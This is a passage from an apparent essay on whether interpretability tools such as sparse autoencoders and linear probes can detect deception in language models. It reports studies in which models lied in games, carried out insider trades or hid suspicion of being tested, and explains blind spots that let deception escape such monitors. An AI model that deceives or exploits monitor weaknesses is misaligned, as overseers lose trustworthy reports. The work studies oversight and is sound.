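| The label covers the kind of deception that matters for safety | The model misled the user in a way that nobody had in mind when choosing the label |

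Smith and colleagues discuss the first assumption through several cases. In the easy case, a model has a deception feature that must be active whenever the model deceives. At the other extreme is a model that is just a huge table of stored answers. Some of the answers might count as deceptive, but nothing about how the table stores them would distinguish them from the rest. Chess programs are a more realistic example. A program may often play discovered attacks, where one piece moves out of the way of another, because its search keeps finding that they work. It can do this without any component that represents discovered attacks. Smith and colleagues do not think language models work in quite this way, but they use the example to show that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a common internal cause. For simple, reflex-like deception, they expect separate mechanisms by default.

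*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports something like the silent latent in practice. In a game adapted from the board game Secret Hitler, 38 models each played a secret faction leader at the point where the other players demand that the leader reveal its side. Every model lied at least once. The researchers then examined SAE latents in a Gemma model, using labels that another language model had written. Latents for "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and only one for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-related latents up or down did not stop the lying, although the same method could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

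DeLeeuw and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and some models played only a couple of games. The results also do not show which assumption failed, the problem Duhem described. The labels may have been wrong, the SAE may have had no suitable latent, or bluffing in a game may not be deception in the relevant sense. But an auditor who relied on those latents would have cleared models that were apparently lying.

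### Why alarms need fewer assumptions

Now suppose latent 4,012 had become active. The auditor reads the session log and finds that the model never ran the tests. Her verdict that the model made a false report rests on the log, so it would stand even if the latent had the wrong label or corresponded to nothing in the network. Anthropic used latents partly in this way in the Mythos Preview audit, to select transcripts for people to read.

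Behavioural evidence can't support a clean result in the same way, because a careful deceiver and an honest model behave alike. The difference also shows up in the probabilities. Suppose the latent activates in 5% of sessions where the model deceives and in 1% of honest ones.

- An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by 0.05 / 0.01 = 5.
- Silence multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96.

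This latent misses nearly all deception, but the cases where it fires are still worth following up. When it doesn't fire, the auditor should be almost as worried as before. If it fired on 95% of deception instead, not firing would multiply the odds of deception by 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.05, and the auditor could be much less worried.

To find out which sort of latent she has, the auditor must estimate how much deception it misses, which requires confirmed cases of deception. False alarms are easier to estimate because ordinary sessions are plentiful and presumably mostly honest. Anthropic similarly ran its check for unspoken test awareness on real coding sessions.

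Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asks whether one would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure of not having missed a deception circuit. A commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Nanda replied that, as people currently use the word "understand", the understood part could still carry hidden content, for example in the exact values of the latents. He still wants interpretability among a developer's safeguards, because its errors are partly independent of those of behavioural tests.

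An alarm needs fewer assumptions when it can be confirmed without the tool, but some alarms are no easier to confirm than a clean result. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview often suspected it was being tested without saying so. By definition, the transcript doesn't show this suspicion, so the finding depends on many of the assumptions in the table.

### The theory-free ideal

The philosopher Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning in general can never do without assumptions, however good its tools become. Andrews criticises the "theory-free ideal", the view that science should minimise or even eliminate theoretical input. Machine learning relies on induction, drawing conclusions about new cases from old ones. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no number of past sunrises guarantees another. We need a concept of a sunrise even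 to count them as instances of one phenomenon.

Andrews also cites a related mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorems. If every possible world is equally likely, no learning algorithm generalises better than any other on average. An algorithm that does well in our world does so because its built-in assumptions suit that world. Andrews acknowledges that philosophers disagree about what the theorems imply.

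The paper's cautionary example comes from genetics. Biologists who measure the activity of thousands of genes in single cells often compress the data into a two-dimensional plot. They first apply principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and then t-SNE or a similar method called UMAP. Supporters have promoted this workflow as free of human bias. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested UMAP on data with a known, simple shape. The plot obscured the shape and showed groupings that did not exist.

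In another part of their study, DeLeeuw and colleagues plotted SAE activations using principal component analysis followed by t-SNE. The plots appeared to separate responses in which a model carried out insider trades from responses in which it refused. The separation may be real, but a plot of this kind is weak evidence for it. The latents that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". The tool may therefore have detected the trades themselves rather than dishonesty.

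Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on Andrews to argue that explanations based on SAEs are theory-laden. Although an SAE is trained on unlabelled activations, the method assumes that the network represents features as directions and that only a few are active at a time. The choice of SAE adds further assumptions. A TopK SAE keeps only the most active latents for each token, and a JumpReLU SAE sets any latent below a threshold to zero. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, both designs assume that a feature is rarely important when it is only weakly active. An auditor using either design could therefore miss signs of deception that are only weakly active.

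They think trained networks contain explanations of their own behaviour that researchers can extract, so they do not conclude that the field should give up. They conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this principle holds. The principle is itself a general claim about networks, much broader than any in the table.

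### Why data alone cannot pick out the right description

Ayonrinde and Jaburi support their case with a mathematical result. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues studied methods that try to recover, without labels, the separate factors behind a set of data, such as the position and colour of an object in a picture. They proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the method and the data.

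A simple case shows why. Suppose two independent factors, x and y, generate the data, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new factors:

a = (x + y) / √2 and b = (x − y) / √2

The new factors a and b are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Since x = (a + b) / √2 and y = (a − b) / √2, a and b can generate any data that x and y can. But the new factors mix the old ones, because a change in x alone changes both a and b. Someone who sees only the data can't tell which pair is the real one. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent factors, whether or not they follow bell curves. Even infinite data would not help (*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2020).

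Locatello et al. (2019) trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six leading methods. How well a model separated the factors that vary across the images seemed to depend more on its random starting point and settings than on the method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without labels.

The theorem is about arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues say the task may still be possible in practice if real data have structure that one can exploit with the right assumptions. They mention an older result that independent factors can be recovered from a linear mixture if the factors are not normally distributed.

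An SAE also relies on assumptions to select one description over another. Suppose x and y are usually zero and rarely active together. When only x is active, with a value of 1, a and b are both about 0.71. Describing this state takes one active factor with x and y but two with a and b, so an SAE trained to use few active latents will learn x and y. That is the right result if the network's own features are sparse. If they aren't, the SAE will still produce a tidy dictionary, and inspecting the dictionary won't show that it is wrong.

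The theorem covers methods that only observe data, while an auditor can also change activations and see what the model does. Locatello and colleagues have therefore shown only that unlabelled activations can't justify the assumptions of a tool that learns from them. Their result leaves open whether auditors can find the right description of a network.

### Trusting a tool by its record

Some people object to premise 2 because they care less about what a tool detects than about whether it works. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert to probes", which he considers simple, boring and effective. If a probe has been right about past cases, perhaps an auditor can trust it without any view about what the network represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to believing an oracle because its earlier prophecies came true. They want interpretability to provide reasons instead,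 but a developer who mainly wants to catch misconduct might accept a reliable probe without them.

Some detectors have already performed very well in tests. *Rift* (2026) reports that a score called residual rank was higher for every lie the tested models invented than for truthful answers about the same facts. This held even when the researchers told the models to make their lies sound natural so that the user would never suspect.

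But to compile a record, researchers must know which answers were deceptive, and Smith and colleagues argue that for strategic deception they mostly don't. In MASK, a set of tests, an answer is classed as dishonest if it contradicts facts in the prompt. In one test, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but its answer also described the agent's ramrod posture and steady voice, so it reads more like fiction than the lie it is under MASK's rules. When the researchers followed MASK prompts by telling Gemini to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini.

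In another experiment, the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. This time it was very hard to talk Gemini out of it. Smith and colleagues suspect that the prompt had changed what the model believed, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie. The same false sentence can be a deception, a performance or an honest mistake, so researchers have to decide what the model believed and wanted before they can label it, even though auditors were supposed to use the detector to find that out.

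Today's models often write out their deceptive plans while reasoning, which makes some cases easy to label. A detector's record on those cases doesn't show whether it would catch deception that a model never puts into words. The perfect score in *Rift* is open to a similar doubt. *Rift* compares strategic lies with cooperative truthful answers, so the signal might reflect some other difference between strategic and cooperative situations instead of deception.

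A record also doesn't explain why a tool works. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, put this as "validation is not identification". If steering a latent changes a model's behaviour, the researcher learns that the intervention had an effect, but not that the latent is the mechanism the model normally uses. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Half treated a performance measure as support for a causal claim without separating the two. They chose the papers by hand, so the counts are weak evidence about the whole field. A follow-up on 30 papers also found no such sections, but the two people coding them saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed assumptions stated in the main text.

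The objection weakens premise 2 but does not refute it. Someone who trusts a probe because of its record can drop most of the table, but must still assume that the labels were right and that new cases resemble the old ones. These assumptions are modest for a probe that detects requests for weapon instructions, since anyone can read the request and check, but much less modest for one that detects hidden aims.

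### Checking assumptions in one model

According to premise 3, the assumptions concern networks in general, but an auditor could check many of them in the network she is auditing. She could get the model to state falsehoods in situations where its beliefs are clear, and see whether latent 4,012 activates. She could test whether a direction separates those falsehoods from true statements, and repeat the test at other layers. If the checks succeed, she has evidence about this model whether or not other networks work the same way.

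Andrews's argument is compatible with this defence, because Andrews uses "theory" to mean any knowledge or conception of the subject. The paper's main example of success is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers built in much specific knowledge, such as how related proteins vary across species and how the parts of a protein can bond. Andrews also cites the philosopher John Norton, who argues that good inductions are supported by local facts about the subject rather than by universal rules. If Norton is right, an auditor may need to know many facts about the network being audited but few laws that hold for all networks.

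This defence is harder to sustain for clean verdicts. To learn how often the latent misses deliberate, well-hidden deception by this model, the auditor needs confirmed examples of it. She will have none if the model is honest or if it hides its deception well. She therefore has to use evidence from other models, or from a model organism, which is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Either way, she assumes that deception looks similar inside different networks, which is a general claim about representation.

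Smith and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such evidence carries over. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but the model may have learned only a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare such reflexes to an opossum playing dead, and contrast both with a poker player who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A detector that works on a model with a reflex might fail on one that bluffs. Training a model to hold a false belief and then lie about it would be closer to deliberate deception, but researchers would still have to verify that the model held the belief.

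Premise 3 is too broad as stated. It holds for the verdict that developers would most like to have, that a model is free of hidden deception, but not for an alarm that a log can confirm. An auditor can also replace several of the general claims in the table with local checks. The general claims behind a verdict of no hidden deception are narrow, far short of a complete theory of how networks learn. How much they weaken the verdict depends on how well the evidence supports them. Most audit tools assume that networks represent features as directions, so that claim is the natural one to examine first.

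## Whether networks represent concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. It grew out of work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a program learns for each word. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and others found that the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so a single vector seemed to stand for the change of gender. Such arithmetic works more often on some tests than on others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of embeddings scored 75% on one collection of analogies and below 30% on a larger one. The survey counts 612 papers that had used the hypothesis by name by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify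 a probe, a steering vector or an SAE.

### Three claims under one name

Researchers use the name for at least three claims about an activation h:

- **Readable:** a linear probe can detect the concept in h along some fixed direction.
- **Changeable:** adding a fixed vector to h changes the concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts alone.
- **Composed by addition:** h is a sum of vectors, one for each feature present, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

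Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested composition by addition on an image-processing network. They gave it a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The activations for the two single pictures added up to approximately the activation for the combined one. Ten further examples showed the same effect, which disappeared when they added pixels instead of activations.

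An auditor may need one direction to read a concept and a different one to change it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with the features "cat" and "happy". With made-up numbers, suppose a network adds (1, 0) to its activation when a text is about cats and (1, 1) when the text is happy. The probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, since it gives 1 for cats, 0 for happiness, and 1 for both together. The probe (0, 1) reads "happy". But if the auditor adds the cat probe to the activation, the reading for "cat" rises by 2 and the reading for "happy" falls by 1, so she would make the text less happy as well as more about cats. To change "cat" alone, she has to add (1, 0).

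*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, although computers store both as lists of numbers of the same length. Its main example is a well-known study of how models refuse requests. In that study, researchers added a vector to the activations, an operation whose result depends on the vector's length. They also separately removed everything along the vector's direction, which gives the same result whatever the vector's length. They reported both results as evidence for a single "refusal direction". Yao and colleagues accept both operations but argue that the results concern different claims.

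A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Lee and colleagues want researchers to say each time whether they are claiming that a representation forms or that later computation depends on it.

### A formal statement for the last layer

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) showed how reading a concept and changing it are related at the last step before a model's output. At that step, the model has an activation λ for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. It gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)).

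They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen. The concept W has a linear representation if the differences between paired words all point the same way, so that γ(queen) − γ(king) = α γ_W. The number α is positive and may vary from pair to pair. Readability follows in one line:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king) = α (λ · γ_W)

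The dot product with γ_W therefore fixes how strongly the model favours "queen" over "king", up to the factor α.

For steering, Park and colleagues define another vector, λ_W, from pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". They prove that λ_W · γ_W is positive, and that λ_W · γ_Z is zero for any concept Z that can vary independently of W, such as the choice between English and French. Adding c λ_W to the activation therefore changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by α c (λ_W · γ_W) but leaves the odds of "king" against the French "roi" the same.

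In general, γ_W and λ_W point in different directions, but they coincide if one measures angles so that independent concepts are perpendicular. Researchers have to choose how to measure angles because training does not fix them. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix and making the compensating change to λ gives a model with identical outputs and different angles. Yao and colleagues add that the hypothesis in its usual forms doesn't require any measure of angle, though much of the evidence for it does. Anthropic relied on such a measure in the Mythos Preview audit when it used cosine similarity to compare the latent for risky code with emotion vectors.

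Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. The researchers also added the gender vector while the model processed the phrase "Long live the". As they added more of it, "queen" overtook "king", which eventually dropped out of the five most likely next words.

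These results cover only the last layer, while Anthropic's SAE was about two thirds of the way through its model. They are also limited to concepts that pairs of single tokens can express, which excludes truthfulness, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. A critique of both papers, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found that the perpendicular directions they report appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so this part of the evidence is weak. The critique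 weakens the word-pair result less, because that result was already compared with random pairs.

### Packing in more features than dimensions

A layer with d neurons can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably has to represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network does this by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

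Superposition works only when few features are active at once. For example, three directions fit in a plane at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If one feature is active at strength 1, its own direction gives a reading of 1 and the other two give −0.5, so a cut-off of 0 identifies it. If two features are active, each of their readings drops to 0.5, which is still above the cut-off. But if all three are active, the vectors cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were.

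Garg and colleagues bounded the number of neurons a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active at a time and a linear probe must recover each one to within a fixed error. They proved that a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and that at least about (k² / log k) × log(m/k) are necessary, again up to a constant factor. In the k² log m formula, squaring the number of stored features only doubles the number of neurons, while doubling the number of features active at once quadruples it. Adding a cut-off and a simple non-linear step to the probes doesn't reduce the number of neurons needed by much.

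If any algorithm can be used to recover the features, older results show that about k log(m/k) neurons are enough, so doubling k only roughly doubles the number needed. A layer could therefore hold combinations of features that a non-linear procedure can recover but linear probes cannot. Training may favor linearly readable features, because each layer begins with a linear step and can use them most easily. But several layers together could carry out a more complicated procedure. The theorems establish what is possible with d neurons, but not what training produces.

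Because of this overlap, an auditor's reading for one feature also picks up others. For example, an unrelated feature could lower a reading for deception. Writers on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread distinguish a network's "real weights" from the "interference weights" that such overlap produces. They think alignment work can probably mostly ignore the interference, but they are not fully convinced. They suggest that this question may decide whether anyone can analyse a whole network mechanistically.

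### Some features or nearly all of them

Lewis Smith, who works on Google DeepMind's interpretability team but was giving his own views, argued in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that researchers often fail to separate a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong claim is that all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak claim well supported and the strong one probably false. He pointed out that finding many directions is little evidence that the network contains nothing else.

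Some researchers have proposed listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. That plan requires both the strong claim and the assumption that every direction has a meaning people can recognise in isolation. Smith treats these as separate assumptions and calls the combination the strong feature hypothesis. A network might, for example, keep a counter, as a program does when it repeats a step ten times. The counter could have its own direction and still make no sense to someone who only looks at the texts that activate it.

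One of his reasons for doubt comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player might choose a move by consulting a mental picture of the board, but something then has to choose a move from the picture. If that required another picture, the process would never end. At some point the player must have the right dispositions without an inner statement of the rule they follow. Dennett called this tacit representation. A model's tendency to mislead people might also be tacit, like a chess program's habit of playing discovered attacks, and have no direction of its own.

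Lee and colleagues object instead that almost nothing could refute the weak claim that some features are directions. When someone finds a feature that isn't a direction, a supporter can answer that it was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. A claim that specific may hold for one network and fail for the next. A theorem described in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) offers limited help in generalizing between networks. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them, but two models from different developers will not match that closely.

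### A concept with no direction

A concept can be fully present in an activation and still have no direction. For example, suppose a layer stores two values, A and B, on separate axes. A is +1 if the model represents a claim as true and −1 if it represents the claim as false. B is +1 if the model's answer to the user is that the claim is true and −1 if the answer is that it is false. The concept of interest is "A and B differ", which means that the model's answer contradicts its internal representation of the claim.

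| Model's belief (A) | Model's statement (B) | Activation | A and B differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | (1, 1) | No |
| True | False | (1, −1) | Yes |
| False | True | (−1, 1) | Yes |
| False | False | (−1, −1) | No |

A common way to find a steering vector, as *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) explains, is to subtract the average of the activations without the concept from the average of those with it. If the activations with the concept are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and those without it are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both averages are (0, 0), so the difference is zero and the method gives no direction.

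Training a probe instead doesn't solve the problem. A linear probe computes a score w₁A + w₂B + c and outputs "differ" when the score is positive. To get all four cases right, it needs positive scores for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Those two scores add up to 2c, so c must be positive. It also needs negative scores for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. Since c can't be both, a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

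One such probe outputs "differ" when A − B is greater than 1. It detects when the model denies something it believes, but not when the model asserts something it disbelieves. If lies of the second kind make up only 2% of the test set, the probe will miss all of them and still be 98% accurate.

The information needed to detect lying is present, because A × B is −1 exactly when A and B differ. An auditor could also read A and B with separate linear probes and compare the results, but only if she already knew that lying meant a mismatch between them. If a later layer computes the product and stores it on a third axis, the concept has a direction in that layer and a linear probe will find it.

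Something similar happened with a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time. In 2023 Nanda and others used probes to tell whether a stone belonged to the player about to move, and these were right 99% of the time. Colour has the same structure as the example, because a stone is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. The network had a direction for "mine" and "yours", and researchers had been looking for the wrong concept. This result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows a problem for auditors, who don't know in advance which concepts a network uses.

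Auditors could switch to non-linear probes, which would easily solve the four-case problem. However, a non-linear probe might do so by multiplying A and B itself, even if the network never compares the two. Some researchers use linear probes because these probes are too simple to compute the answer themselves.

### Where directions have worked

Lee and colleagues list studies that found linear representations of the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books, and political leanings. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that a simple linear probe could separate true statements from false ones across a range of topics. A 2025 study of hallucination, persuasion, refusal, sycophancy, and truthfulness found that probes and steering both worked best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model.

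The weak claim therefore has a lot of support, including for some concepts that matter to auditors, but explanations for it are less satisfactory. Klindt and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify its inputs should represent the underlying factors linearly. For language models, proofs that training favours linear structure apply to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues note that the known non-linear cases come most often from the last layer.

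Frequency in the training data may be part of the explanation. In 2025 Jack Merullo and others studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. They found that a linear map could take a model from one to the other when the two names often appeared together in training, but not when they rarely did, as with companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of fact well, so a model can evidently know something without holding it in the linear form that researchers were looking for.

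Steering results are harder to interpret because they depend on small technical choices. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seemed impossible to steer until the researchers slightly changed which tokens and layers they took the vector from. A failed attempt to steer is therefore weak evidence that a concept has no direction.

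### Circles and onions

The best-known counterexamples come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024). *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* used SAEs to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension, and found that the days of the week and the months of the year each lie on a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

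In an idealised version, the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so a reading along the first axis is the same for both. No single vector represents "one day later", because the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). A linear probe can still identify Tuesday, because the dot product with Tuesday's position is 1 for Tuesday and at most 0.62 for any other day. Whether the day of the week counts as linear therefore depends on whether the task is to recognise a particular day or to move through the week.

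Later studies found more shapes. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three language models represent numbers along a spiral when doing two-digit addition.

Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a case that departs further from directions. They trained small recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, to memorise a sequence and repeat it. Networks with 48 or 64 units marked each position in the sequence by magnitude, not by its own directions as the researchers had expected. A rough analogy is storing the digits 4, 7 and 2 in the number 4.72, where the size of each part shows its place and the 4 must be removed to read the 7. The researchers compare the result to an onion, because every direction cuts through several layers at once.

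Larger networks, with 128 to 1,024 units, learned separate linear subspaces for each position, though onion-like mechanisms could also work with those. The task was artificial, and most current language models are transformers, which have a different design. The onion is good evidence that training can produce a representation with no useful directions, but weak evidence that such representations are common in the models auditors examine.

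### Steering vectors that match no latent

If a steering vector for theft is the model's direction for theft, and an SAE has also found that direction, the two should match. Shukla tested this in *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026), using 950 concepts and a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B-IT. The concepts came from CryptoBench, a set of computer-security concepts, and *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering. Shukla made steering vectors by four methods at five layers, decomposed them with SAEs, and checked whether the latent for the intended concept was among the top 20.

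Vectors matched the latents for their concepts for at most 0.4% of concepts, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors from analytical methods overlapped mainly with latents for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour the most and were nearly perpendicular to the latents for their concepts.

Shukla presents this as a test of the linear representation hypothesis, but the prediction also depends on the SAE. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) had already described why SAEs handle steering vectors badly: the vectors differ from the activations the SAE was trained on, and they contain negative amounts of some features. A vector that makes a model more polite may consist partly of "less rude", and a latent can't take a value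 below zero. The latents may also be the wrong kind, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* notes that latents tied to a model's output steer better than latents tied to its input. Shukla's result supports Lin and Liu's warning about inferring mechanisms from steering, but it is weaker evidence on whether the model has a direction for the concept.

### Which verdicts need the strong claim

Auditors rarely need every version of the hypothesis at once.

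| Verdict | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "This user is asking for weapon instructions" | The concept has a readable direction on inputs like this one |
| "Suppressing test awareness made the model misbehave" | Some vector changes test awareness and little else |
| "The model deceived nobody in this session" | Readable directions cover every form of deception the model might use |
| "None of the model's features is dangerous" | Nearly all features are directions, the auditor has found them all, and people can tell what each one means |

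The verdicts about weapon instructions and test awareness each depend only on the weak claim holding for one concept, which the auditor can test. The verdict that no feature is dangerous requires the strong claim as well as other assumptions.

The verdict that there was no deception assumes that the network represents deception as a direction. This assumes more than that some features are directions, but less than that practically all are. An auditor could try to show that it holds for the particular model, but she lacks the confirmed examples of hidden deception she would need. If she argues instead that practically all features are directions, so deception must be one too and a good enough search would have found it, she is using the strong claim to fill a gap in the evidence about one network.

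The published examples are a poor guide to how common exceptions to the hypothesis are, because most researchers have looked with linear tools, which are bad at finding anything else. Csordás and colleagues observe that causal analyses typically intervene only on linear representations. This weakens the reply, open to defenders of the hypothesis, that exceptions are rare, even though the survey by Lee and colleagues lists more linear findings than non-linear ones.

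A better reply is that the exceptions are still linear in a broader sense. A circle lies in a plane, and Yao and colleagues regard a feature that occupies a two-dimensional subspace as compatible with linearity. Engels and colleagues similarly kept the superposition hypothesis but revised it to allow features with several dimensions. An auditor who knows the right plane can read the day of the week from it, or erase the day by removing the plane.

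The broader hypothesis, which allows a concept to occupy a small subspace, works for circles. But "A and B differ" also lies in a plane, and no linear probe can read it there. Removing the plane would erase the concept along with everything else the layer stores about A and B. Under the broader hypothesis, an auditor knows only that the information is somewhere in a small subspace, which is not enough to read it. The hypothesis also rules out less as the allowed subspaces get larger, since every activation lies in the full activation space.

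Defenders can also point out that a short step along the circle of days is almost straight, so a probe or steering vector may work well on a narrow range of inputs even if the whole representation is curved. That is enough for a monitor that developers test and use on the same kind of coding session. But the direction can change with the inputs. Half a week around the circle, for example, the direction that means "later" has reversed. Success on a narrow range of inputs is therefore a poor basis for conclusions about situations the auditor has not tried.

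## Whether sparse-autoencoder latents are real units of the network

Even if a network represents every concept as a direction, an auditor still has to find the right directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) picks directions that let it rebuild activations from a few of them at a time. Researchers chose that goal, and it differs from the one the network was trained on. For an audit, a latent is a real unit if it matches a feature, meaning that the network represents some property in the latent's direction and the latent is active when that property is present.

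### How an SAE turns activations into latents

An SAE has an encoder, which computes latents from an activation x, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the latents:

z = g(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each latent has a row in W_enc, and the dot product of that row with the activation x measures how well x fits the pattern the latent detects. The encoder adds the bias b_enc and applies the function g, which sets most of the results to zero. The output of g is z, the latents' values. Each latent also has a column in W_dec, which is its direction in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, adds up the results and adds a second bias. The direction used to detect a latent's pattern can therefore differ from the direction used to reconstruct the activation.

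In the original design, training minimises the average of this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the latents, which can't be negative, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

The earlier password activation, (1.8, 2.4, 2), was the sum of two perpendicular directions with strengths 3 and 2. If λ is 1, latent values of 3 and 2 give no error and a penalty of 5. But for a component of strength s, the loss is lowest when the latent's value is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The SAE can therefore lower the loss to 4.5 by using values of 2.5 and 1.5, which give an error of 0.5 and a penalty of 4. A third perpendicular component with a strength of 0.4 would get a latent value of zero, so this design can also miss a faint sign of deception.

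Researchers label the latents after training the autoencoder, usually with the help of a language model. In a typical procedure, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts on which a latent was most active to describe briefly. A second copy of the model then received the description and 100 other texts, half of which activated the latent, and predicted which ones did. The label's score is the share of correct predictions. There is no agreed procedure, however. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, point out that a vague label may be enough to tell the most activating texts from random ones, while a very specific label may miss texts that activate the latent moderately.

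### What each design can and cannot find

SAE designs differ mainly in the encoder's nonlinearity, g. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out how concepts must be arranged for each design to give every concept its own latents.

| Design | How it keeps most latents at zero | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative values to zero and penalises total activity | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
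| JumpReLU | Sets values below a learned threshold to zero and penalises the number of active latents | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero | Concepts lie at different angles and all have the same number of dimensions |

Suppose a network represents its suspicion of being tested along a single direction, with 0 for none, 1 for mild suspicion and 3 for certainty. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a cut-off. If it is active at 1, it must also be active at either 0 or 3, so no latent can be active for mild suspicion alone. If we ignore the biases in a TopK SAE, tripling an activation triples every latent's value and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the same latents are active for mild suspicion as for certainty.

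Hindupur and colleagues first tested these predictions on clusters of points they had placed in a plane, some close to the origin and some farther out. A straight line could separate each outer cluster from the rest, but not the inner ones. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent is active on all of a cluster's points and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster and never more than about 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents did fairly poorly on both.

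The test of the assumption about dimensions used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, respectively. TopK reconstructed a cluster with less than 20% error only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster and mostly avoided this problem.

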